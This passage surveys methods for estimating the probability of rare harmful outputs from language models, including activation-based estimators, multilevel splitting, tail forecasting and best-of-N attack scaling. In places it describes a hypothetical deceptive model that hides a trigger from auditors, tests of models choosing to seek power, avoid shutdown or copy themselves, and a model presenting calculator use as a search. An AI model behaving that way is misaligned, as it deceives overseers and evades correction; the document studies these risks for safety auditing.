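Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works on the final activation vector, which the model maps linearly to logits. It first whitens the vectors, rescaling them so that their components are uncorrelated. It then splits each vector into a part a, along one chosen direction, and a remainder b. The direction is that of the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target.

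The method then assumes that a and b are independent, so that any a could have occurred with any b. From n real vectors it can form n² combinations, and p̂ is the share of them that produce the target:

p̂ = (1/n²) · #{(i, j) : a_i + b_j produces the target}.

With 65,536 real vectors there are about 4.3 billion combinations. Sorting the a values lets a computer count the successes without checking every pair.

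The gain depends on how much a and b each contribute to the target. If both must be unusually large, by similar amounts, about 1/√p samples are enough, compared with 1/p for naive sampling. If only a matters, recombining the parts gives no gain. Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated but doesn't guarantee that they are independent, so they can still tend to be extreme together. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD far more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off before matching the search methods. The extra samples would have removed random error, so the remaining error had to come from assuming independence.

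### The first ranking

To score the estimates, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of truth to estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. An estimate of zero costs infinity, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted curve, p̂ → a·p̂^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss against the known answers and scoring each token with a curve fitted to the others.

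The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The constant guess represents naive sampling, and the Gaussian fit is a simple form of extrapolation.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The two search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did best on average, followed by QLD, and the Gaussian fit barely improved on guessing. ITGIS was better on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models being less linear. Results also varied a lot between types of prompt. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for one type and 2.19 for Spanish words, where QLD did better, at 1.77.

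The fitted curve is a problem for using these methods in an audit, because fitting it requires the true probabilities of comparable rare events, and an auditor who already had those would have little need for an estimator.

### Estimates of exactly zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark without the curve. For the rarest tokens, ITGIS and MHIS often returned exactly zero. The formula for p̂ adds up the weights of failing prompts, so if the search finds none, the estimate is zero however common failures are. This is likely with text because the gradient only describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change.

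Finding no failures among prompts drawn from r is weak evidence that p is small. Let Λ be the largest value of D(x)/r(x), the same kind of ratio that limits how far a bound carries over to new prompts. If none of n independent draws from r fails, the failure rate under r is at most about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so p is at most about 3Λ/n. Λ is at least 1 because the probabilities in D and in r each add up to 1. Without some assumption about where the failures lie, this bound is no better than the bound from n failure-free prompts drawn at random from D, and it is usually worse.

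### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu's alternative rests on multilevel splitting, which estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger conditional ones. It needs a score s that measures how close a case is to failure. With rising thresholds L_1 < L_2 < … < L_K, where reaching L_K counts as failure, and L_0 = −∞,

p = Π_k P(s ≥ L_k | s ≥ L_{k−1}).

The method starts with a population of random cases, called particles. It sets a threshold that a fixed share of them reach, discards the rest, and copies the survivors until the population is back to full size. It then moves each copy at random, without letting it fall below the threshold, so that the copies spread out. It repeats these steps with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches the failure point, then multiplies the survival rates to estimate the probability of failure.

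Suppose there are 1,000 particles and seven levels, and a tenth of the particles survive each level. The estimated probability is 0.1^7, or one in ten million. In the ideal case, where the particles at each level are independent draws, each survival rate has a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The seven variances add up to about 0.063, so the estimate has a relative error of about √0.063, or 25 percent. Naive sampling with n draws has a relative variance of about 1/(np) for an output of probability p, so matching this accuracy would take 1/(0.063 × 10^−7), or about 160 million draws.

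The 7,000 particles account for only part of the computation, because the method also has to move the copies. With 900 moves per particle after each of the first six levels, it evaluates the score about 5.4 million times, still roughly a thirtieth of what naive sampling needs.

Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers in 2019, moving the images themselves. ARC, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has pointed out that the same approach on prompts would still have to find prompts that fail. Parulekar and Liu avoid this by moving activations instead. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), collects 65,536 final-layer activation vectors from random prompts, whitens them, and fits a distribution to them. It starts with 2,000 of the vectors as particles. Each particle's score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so failure begins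 at zero. About 40 percent of particles survive each level, so reaching a probability of one in ten million takes about 18 levels. The gradient pulls particles towards typical activations, and only the rising thresholds drive them towards the target.

### The assumption in the fitted distribution

In the ideal case, splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under the distribution the particles follow. In GA-AMLS, the particles follow the fitted distribution, so the estimate is unbiased for p only if the fit is accurate far out in the tails. The particles may also fail to spread out fully between levels, and some may reach activations that no prompt could produce.

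Parulekar and Liu fitted a Student-t distribution to each coordinate separately. This distribution is bell-shaped but gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does, and a setting called the degrees of freedom controls how much more. They tested this setting on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal prompts and the two-layer model. The share of estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low was 0 percent with 3 degrees of freedom, 8 percent with 5 (their default), 50 percent with 10, and 92 percent with a normal distribution. On two other kinds of prompt, the choice made little difference.

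A sample of 65,536 activations contains almost no direct evidence about events with a probability of one in a billion, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. The method also fits each coordinate separately, which keeps part of QLD's assumption that the coordinates are independent. When Parulekar and Liu let the coordinates become extreme together, the 8 percent figure for hexadecimal prompts fell to zero.

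Repeating the run doesn't reveal this kind of error, so an auditor could easily mistake consistent estimates for accurate ones. Five GA-AMLS runs on the same token usually agreed to within about 25 percent, but the typical error across tokens ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and type of prompt.

### How the penalty changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu also proposed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss for one event is

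p^{α−2−γ} · ∫_p^{p̂} (t − p)(t + κ)^{−α} dt.

The small constant κ keeps the loss finite. The exponent α sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At α = 1.5 (with κ negligible), an estimate ten times too low has the same loss as one ten times too high. Larger values of α penalise underestimates more, and α = 2 with κ = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The parameter γ gives rarer events extra weight.

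The table shows average losses with γ = 0. Figures are comparable only within a column.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 860 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

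The search methods, which led Wu and Hilton's ranking, now come last. The main reason is that nothing repairs their zeros. How far behind they are depends on κ, which sets the price of a zero, and their losses fall steeply when κ is larger. (Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, so the earlier ranking was slightly unfair to QLD.)

Which of the two activation methods performs better depends on α. GA-AMLS beats or nearly ties QLD when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, but QLD does better when underestimates are penalized more, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

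For an audit of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6. At α = 4, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is about 1,750 times the penalty for one ten times too high. QLD seems the better choice for an auditor with those priorities. It is also much faster, taking about 1.3 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with nearly seven minutes for GA-AMLS.

QLD tends to overestimate probabilities, but it can also underestimate them. With hexadecimal prompts on the two-layer model, its average loss at α = 2 was about 14,600. Overestimates can't produce a loss that large, so QLD must have put at least one token's probability more than 10,000 times too low. Its upward bias comes from dependence between the two parts of the activation vector, and the bias might be downward in another model. An auditor could instead multiply the GA-AMLS estimate by a safety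 factor, but the factor would have to exceed 150,000 to cover every error in this benchmark. On the same prompts and model, GA-AMLS had an average loss of about 152,000, so it must have put at least one token's probability more than 150,000 times too low. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a substitute for certification.

The true probabilities are also uncertain, because they are estimated from samples. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative error of 48 percent. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5. It had done better mainly on the rarer tokens, and on the two-layer model QLD was clearly better on the most common ones.

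### Triggers that give no warning

Searching and splitting both depend on being able to measure partial progress towards a failure. Suppose a model misbehaves only when five particular tokens appear in a row at the start of a prompt, each with a probability of one in 1,000. The full trigger then has a probability of 10^−15. If each correct token raises the score a little, splitting can reach the trigger in 15 levels that each keep a tenth of the particles. With 1,000 particles, the ideal relative error is 37 percent. But if the score stays flat until all five tokens are in place, the auditor can't set intermediate levels and needs about 10^15 random draws to find the trigger.

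A deceptive model could hide its trigger in this way. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that always checks whether the year is 2032 and behaves well until it is. An auditor trying to expose the model by search has to write a prompt that convinces it that it is 2032. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles might not be enough, because a capable model could notice other details that don't fit.

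The probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. Wu and Hilton consider a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into an apparently random string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a particular string, but anyone who knows what the model computes can treat the output as random and estimate the probability of that string at one in 2^256.

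Methods that work on activations don't have to find the trigger, but QLD and GA-AMLS fit a distribution to activations from ordinary prompts. If a mechanism is inactive on all of those prompts, the fitted distribution contains no information about it. Both methods also use activations only from the model's last layer, where a dormant mechanism may leave no trace.

Hilton suggests a way to estimate risk without finding the exact trigger. An auditor who doesn't know which details would be convincing could randomise them, so that a small fraction of the prompts would fool the model, and then estimate the failure probability over that distribution. The estimator must be able to detect the risk from the model's structure, which is what methods that use the weights without sampling aim to do. In 2025, Hilton judged that black-box methods, including importance sampling, still worked better in practice.

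### Whole responses from larger models

Several studies from 2026 estimate the probability of a harmful response rather than the probability of a single token. They hold the prompt fixed and let the model's random choice of tokens vary, so they measure the elicitation probability q(x).

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking a single response per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. The study tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely token, but 74 percent drew at least one harmful response when 10,000 responses were sampled for each request.

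q(x) can be estimated with fewer samples by drawing responses from an unsafe version of the model. This version is created by adding a multiple of the average difference between the model's activations on unsafe and safe examples as it writes. Mixing in the original model's token probabilities, or switching back to the original after a set number of tokens, can keep the two versions close. Each response is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000.

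The unsafe model's closeness to the original matters because the weight of a response is a product over all its tokens. If the unsafe model makes each of 200 tokens 5 percent less likely than the original does, the weight of the whole response is about 28,500. A few such responses can dominate an estimate, or the sample can miss them.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to attack the target model. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. Samples of 10,000 are too small to confirm the first estimate, but direct sampling did confirm that the worst rewordings quickly produce harmful answers. If users chose the 25 rewordings equally often, the worst one alone would make the average at least 6 in 100,000, more than ten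 million times the estimate for the original wording. An accurate q(x) for one prompt can therefore be very far from p.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much smaller probabilities by changing the model's weights. They train the model to produce the event more often while penalising departures from its original behaviour. A yes-or-no outcome can't guide the training when nearly every sample is a "no", so they use a separate, smoother signal. For example, if the event is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command, which the event requires.

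The tests covered more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For events that depend on particular tokens appearing and have probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of estimates for events this rare fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average, which is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. The probabilities of the tested events can be checked, which would usually not be possible for harmful behaviour by an agent.

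The danger from the example with two causes of failure remains, because training can make the easiest routes to an event common while leaving others rare. Yang and colleagues warn that stable weights among the observed samples can't show that every important route is covered. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) instead explores without training a new model, using a random walk over whole responses guided by a score. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found none of them.

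*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to partly written responses. The method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to end in harm. If 990 of 1,000 partial responses look ordinary and 10 look suspicious, it resamples them to 500 of each, but the ordinary group still carries 99 percent of the total weight and the suspicious group 1 percent. The estimated probability of harm is the total weight of the completed responses that are harmful.

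The estimate is exactly unbiased however the researchers form the groups, but the choice of groups greatly affects the result of a single run. Liu and colleagues tested a small story-writing model on a prompt that leads to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With random groups, 91 percent of runs returned zero, slightly worse than the 84 percent expected from naive sampling with the same budget. Estimates from the other runs averaged about 20 times the true probability, so the average over all runs was 73 percent too high. The best version grouped stories by the model's internal activations early in the story and by a toxicity score later, and it returned zero in 3 percent of runs. Its estimated gain over naive sampling was still only about twofold.

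They also ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B, but the harmful responses had probabilities between 0.25 and 3.8 percent, high enough for naive sampling to measure. An auditor who later broadened the definition of harm could reuse the method's samples and still get an unbiased estimate, because they all came from the original model. In one test, reusing importance samples aimed at the narrower definition underestimated the probability of the broader event by about 60 percent.

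### From one response to a long interaction

Single-token events are very different from the conduct that worries safety researchers. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer who feared one particular token could block it, whereas serious harm would more likely involve a long series of actions, such as forming a plan and carrying it out. A formal rule can cover more than single tokens. For example, they suggest defining buggy code as any output that GPT-4 flags as buggy when asked to look for bugs. GPT-4's mistakes then affect the estimate, and every sample requires an extra model call.

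Angell and colleagues sketch, but have not tested, a way to extend importance sampling to conversations. The auditor would alternate between the unsafe model and a simulated user, and multiply the weights of the model's replies. The weights would vary more with every turn. If a typical reply is twice as likely under the original model as under the unsafe one, a conversation with 20 such replies has a weight of about a million. The simulated user also becomes part of D, so if real users respond differently, the estimate is for conversations they don't have.

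## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from a smaller test

A prompt's elicitation probability, q(x), is the chance that it produces a harmful reply. A model may refuse two prompts in a test even though q(x) is one in a billion for the first and one in 500 for the second, and a count of failures would treat them alike. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures q(x) for a modest sample of prompts and uses the highest values to forecast the maximum among many more prompts. The method doesn't search for failures, and the sample need not contain a failure.

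### From the highest probabilities to a forecast

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds:

P_{x∼D}[q(x) ≥ Q(n)] = 1/n.

Among n prompts drawn from D, about one will reach Q(n), so Jones and colleagues use it as their forecast of the highest q(x) in a deployment of that size. Reading the same curve backwards gives the behaviour frequency, which is the share of prompts whose q(x) exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. The curve also helps to estimate the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each of n prompts once:

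1 − Π_i (1 − q(x_i)).

The aggregate risk, averaged over random sets of n prompts, equals 1 − (1−p)^n. This risk can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. A million prompts that each have a q(x) of one in 100,000 will produce about ten harmful replies.

A test of m prompts shows Q(n) directly only for n up to about m. To estimate it for larger n, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially as the value rises, so the tail is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

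Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a line drawn through them directly would soon forecast impossible values. Jones and colleagues first convert each q(x) into a score,

ψ = −log(−log q),

which has no upper or lower limit. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, they assume that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. They find a and b by an ordinary least-squares fit to the ten highest scores in the test. One prompt in n exceeds the score at which S equals 1/n, so the forecast is

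ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, with Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The choice of the Gumbel family rests partly on an analogy with training. A language model's average loss falls predictably with more training, and drawing more prompts and keeping the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so its results may be predictable too. This is a reason to try the method, but the method has to be judged by the accuracy of its forecasts.

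### A worked example with invented numbers

In an invented example, an auditor measures q(x) for 1,000 prompts, and the ten highest values are 0.002, 0.0006, 0.0003, 0.0002, 0.00012, 0.0001, 0.00007, 0.00006, 0.00005 and 0.00004. If the auditor had sampled just one reply to each prompt, the chance of seeing no failures would have been more than 95 percent.

The highest value has a score of −log(−log 0.002), or −1.83. The auditor needs an estimate of S for each score, and the usual estimate for the i-th highest of m scores is i/(m+1). In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) inferred from a published plot that Jones and colleagues also used this rule. The fit gives a = −4.78 and b = −15.75, which produce the following forecasts.

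| Prompts in deployment | Forecast of the highest q(x) |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 1 billion | 70% |

Setting Q(n) to 0.5 and solving for n gives about 40 million, so the forecast is that one prompt in 40 million produces the behaviour at least half the time.

With only ten points, a change in one value can change the forecast considerably. If the highest value were 0.001 instead of 0.002 and the other nine were unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 9 to 5 percent, and the forecast frequency of the behaviour would drop from one in 40 million to one in 400 million.

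### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information. They chose 19 questions about chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, and they removed any that gave away the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The test sets had 100 to 1,000 prompts. The simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000 prompts for forecasts of the highest q(x) and 10,000 to 500,000 for forecasts of aggregate risk.

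Measuring q(x) by sampling replies takes a lot of compute, so most of these tests used one fixed sentence containing the answer in place of "a harmful reply". A single pass through the model gives the exact probability of that sentence. For behaviour frequency, the tests used only the probability of the key word in the sentence. This is higher than the probability of the whole sentence, but using it assumes that an attacker can supply the words before the key word.

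Another experiment tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would make misaligned choices. The model answered 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from the developer). Here q(x) is the probability that the model chooses the misaligned option.

The baseline in the table extrapolates from a normal distribution fitted to all the test set scores. Each error is the average distance between the forecast and true values in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

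| Quantity forecast | Straight-line tail | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest q(x), harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest q(x), misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 means a forecast was off by a factor of about 50. For the harmful sentences, 72 percent of forecasts of the highest q(x) were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share rose to 86 percent when the test had 900 prompts and the deployment 90,000. The straight-line method was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. The errors for misaligned choices were small partly because of easy cases, in which some test prompt had already made the model likely to choose badly. Where no test prompt raised the probability of a bad choice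 above 0.5, the forecasts missed by 14 percentage points on average and the baseline by 18.

The most realistic test used sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 100 per prompt, and counted any reply that contained the key word. The average error in forecasting the highest q(x) was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Reusing the highest value in the test set would have given an error of 0.47. But this experiment had only 10,000 prompts per setting and excluded substances for which an early check had found a prompt that worked more than half the time.

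Forecasts can also help red-teamers decide how to spend a budget. In 223 comparisons, Jones and colleagues forecast whether many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one would produce the higher q(x). The forecasts were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the option that was more often right. When the two true values differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

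Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful reply, rather than of one fixed sentence. They measured 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests and used a random 30 percent to predict the highest values in the other 70 percent. The predictions closely matched the measured values, but the "deployment" set was little more than twice the size of the test set. Each request also had 25 rewordings, so a random split almost certainly put some version of every request in both sets. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well the method works on new kinds of requests.

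### When the tail bends or the sample misses a kind of prompt

The deployments in these experiments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

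Extreme value theory doesn't guarantee that a straight-line forecast will be accurate. The maximum of many draws from a normal distribution tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the normal tail keeps bending downwards, roughly as −ψ²/2 for a score ψ. A line fitted to part of that tail will forecast scores that are too high further out. The bend matters less as the test set grows, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that it may still matter at the sizes people use. If the tail bends upwards instead, the forecasts will be too low.

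They also show that random error remains even if the tail is perfectly straight. With ten points and the usual i/(m+1) rule, this error pushes forecasts upwards on average, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' method overestimated more often than it underestimated.

A much worse error occurs when the sample lacks an entire kind of dangerous prompt. In the invented example, suppose that one prompt in 20,000 uses a trick that works 90 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95 percent chance of including none of these. The ten highest scores are then unchanged, so the forecast for 100,000 prompts is still 9 percent. But those 100,000 prompts will include about five that use the trick, and the true highest q(x) will be at least 90 percent. The error does not show up in the fitted line or in the scatter of points around it.

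The bound from a clean random sample already allows for such a case. If the trick never appears in 1,000 prompts, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence only that it is used on less than 0.3 percent of prompts, which would allow about 300 uses in 100,000. This is much weaker than the forecast, but it's true here. The forecast is more precise because it assumes that the unseen prompts continue the pattern of the seen ones.

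Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts, using messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case it was about 60 times too low, although the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set. They picked that case to illustrate a large error, but a developer would need to extrapolate much further than eightfold.

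Everything so far assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same D. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between the two, and they note that real attackers adapt to the model. The Λ bound limits how much a shift can raise p, but it can't make a fitted line's forecast reliable under a shift. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures yet have tails that differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough.

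Jones and colleagues suggest improving the forecasts by checking which of the three extreme-value families fits best, modelling whether the test set has captured the tail, and adding uncertainty estimates, without which a forecast can't provide the 1−δ confidence required for a guarantee. They also propose updating the forecast during deployment, as each day's traffic adds to the sample and reveals shifts in the prompts. This would help with failures that build up gradually, but not with those that do their damage the first time they occur.

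Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and fine-tune the model to reduce the error of the forecast. Training for this goal alone can make the model more predictable partly by making it worse. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, one such run cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block updates that would raise a prompt's risk score. With that restriction, the squared error fell about 60-fold and the worst leaks became far less likely. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets. These sets contained only kinds of prompt that the training had covered, so an auditor would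 still have no protection against kinds that nobody had thought to include.

### Repeated attempts at the same request

An attacker who can retry needs only one success. If each attempt on a single prompt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1−q)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. At q = 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63 percent. But earlier studies had found that the attack success rate averaged over many requests approaches 100 percent much more slowly, following a power law.

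*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to a few requests with such a low q that they take a very large number of attempts to succeed. These requests dominate the average once the easier ones have succeeded. The share of requests that have not succeeded after k attempts shrinks like k^−b only if the number of requests with q near zero follows a matching power law. The paper explains that Llama 3 8B did not follow this pattern because all 159 harmful requests succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no hard requests remained to dominate the average.

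This scaling of success with repeated attempts depends in the long run on the prompts with the lowest q, whereas Jones and colleagues base their forecast on those with the highest. A good fit at one end of the distribution is therefore no evidence about the other end.

Success after many attempts is usually predicted by fitting a straight line to the results for few attempts, with both axes logarithmic. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that ordinary regression ignores the fact that these points all come from the same samples and vary in precision. A small sample can also miss the part of the curve that determines the results for many attempts. Suppose the share of requests with no success after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1. The 0.9/k term dominates over the first ten attempts, and a line through the values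 at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that about 0.1 percent of requests will have no success after 1,000 attempts. The true share is about 0.6 percent, nearly all of it from the other term. Jones and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own method, since a test set may be too small to reach the part of the tail that matters.

Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the success rates of individual requests, q, follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They choose its two parameters to match the counts of successes and attempts, and they use more of their attempts on requests that have rarely succeeded. Their predictions were the most accurate on harmful requests, mathematics and programming problems, while the straight-line method sometimes predicted success rates above 100 percent. They could check forecasts only up to 10,000 attempts and could not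 measure values of q below about one in 10,000.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same Beta assumption to get a simple formula. If A(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n attempts, then for a larger number N

A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) · (n/N)^α,

where α is the fitted parameter that describes how many requests have q near zero. If 60 percent succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84 percent should succeed within 1,000. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts from 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. They also found that an attack with a lower success rate on one attempt can overtake a rival on many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, this happened by the fifteenth attempt.

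These forecasts cover a tenfold range for a fixed set of harmful requests. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted parameters are specific to that set and may differ for another. Both studies also assume that attempts are independent and that a given request has the same chance of success on every attempt, which does not hold when an attacker learns from each refusal.

### Replaying real conversations

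A developer with enough past traffic can estimate the rates of the more common failures without extrapolating. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. They then compared these rates with those observed after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour across OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

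The median error was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Across all 20 kinds of behaviour, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. They did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half.

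The study gives some direct evidence on whether past prompts can represent future ones. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how the model's tools responded. Without those differences, changes in what users sent would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. Outside auditors can't see private conversations, but they can use WildChat as a rougher substitute. OpenAI found that 95 percent of predictions based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates.

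That is reassuring about common failures on successive versions of one product. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate the method could be expected to measure in these experiments at one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling. They add that even this would miss a danger that comes from a new ability if the old conversations give the model too few chances to use it.

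## How circuits vary between prompts and how many kinds stay unseen

A forecast from sampled prompts goes wrong when the sample lacks a whole kind of dangerous prompt. An audit that reads circuits can go wrong in the same way if the dangerous mechanism is missing from its sample. The auditor therefore wants to know how much of the model's use depends on mechanisms that the sample missed. That requires a way to tell whether the model used the same mechanism on two prompts, which is difficult even for very simple tasks.

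Part of the difficulty is that a circuit for a task is a statistic. Researchers compute it from sampled prompts, much as a survey computes an average height from a sample of people. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, spell out the usual calculation. Each prompt x has a corrupted partner x′, which changes a detail that the answer depends on. The score of an edge e (a connection between two components) on that prompt is the change in the output when the edge carries the activity it would have had on x′:

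S(e, x) = Y(x, with e as on x′) − Y(x),

where Y might measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. The target is the average of this score over all prompts for the task,

μ_e = E_{x∼D}[S(e, x)],

and researchers estimate it by averaging over their sample. The circuit is whatever remains after they discard the edges with weak scores. A new sample gives new averages, so edges near the cut-off can move in or out.

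### One task, many circuits

A standard test case is indirect-object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, instead of averaging across prompts. Their 3,000 prompts combined 15 wordings with the two possible orders of the names in the opening clause. They used GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

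The method works backwards from the output through the attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. When a head attends strongly from one token to another, the method splits the model's internal state at those tokens into contributions from earlier components. It removes the most influential contributions until the attention falls below a threshold, and each removed contribution becomes an edge in the circuit. An edge therefore records which component sent the information and the signal it sent, which is the direction in which that component changed the internal state.

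To compare two circuits A and B, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of elements in both divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.

None of the three models used a single circuit for all the prompts. The GPT-2 circuits fell into two clusters, one for each order of the names. Pythia's fell into a larger number of small clusters, grouped by the wording of the prompts. Gemma's did not separate clearly by name order or wording.

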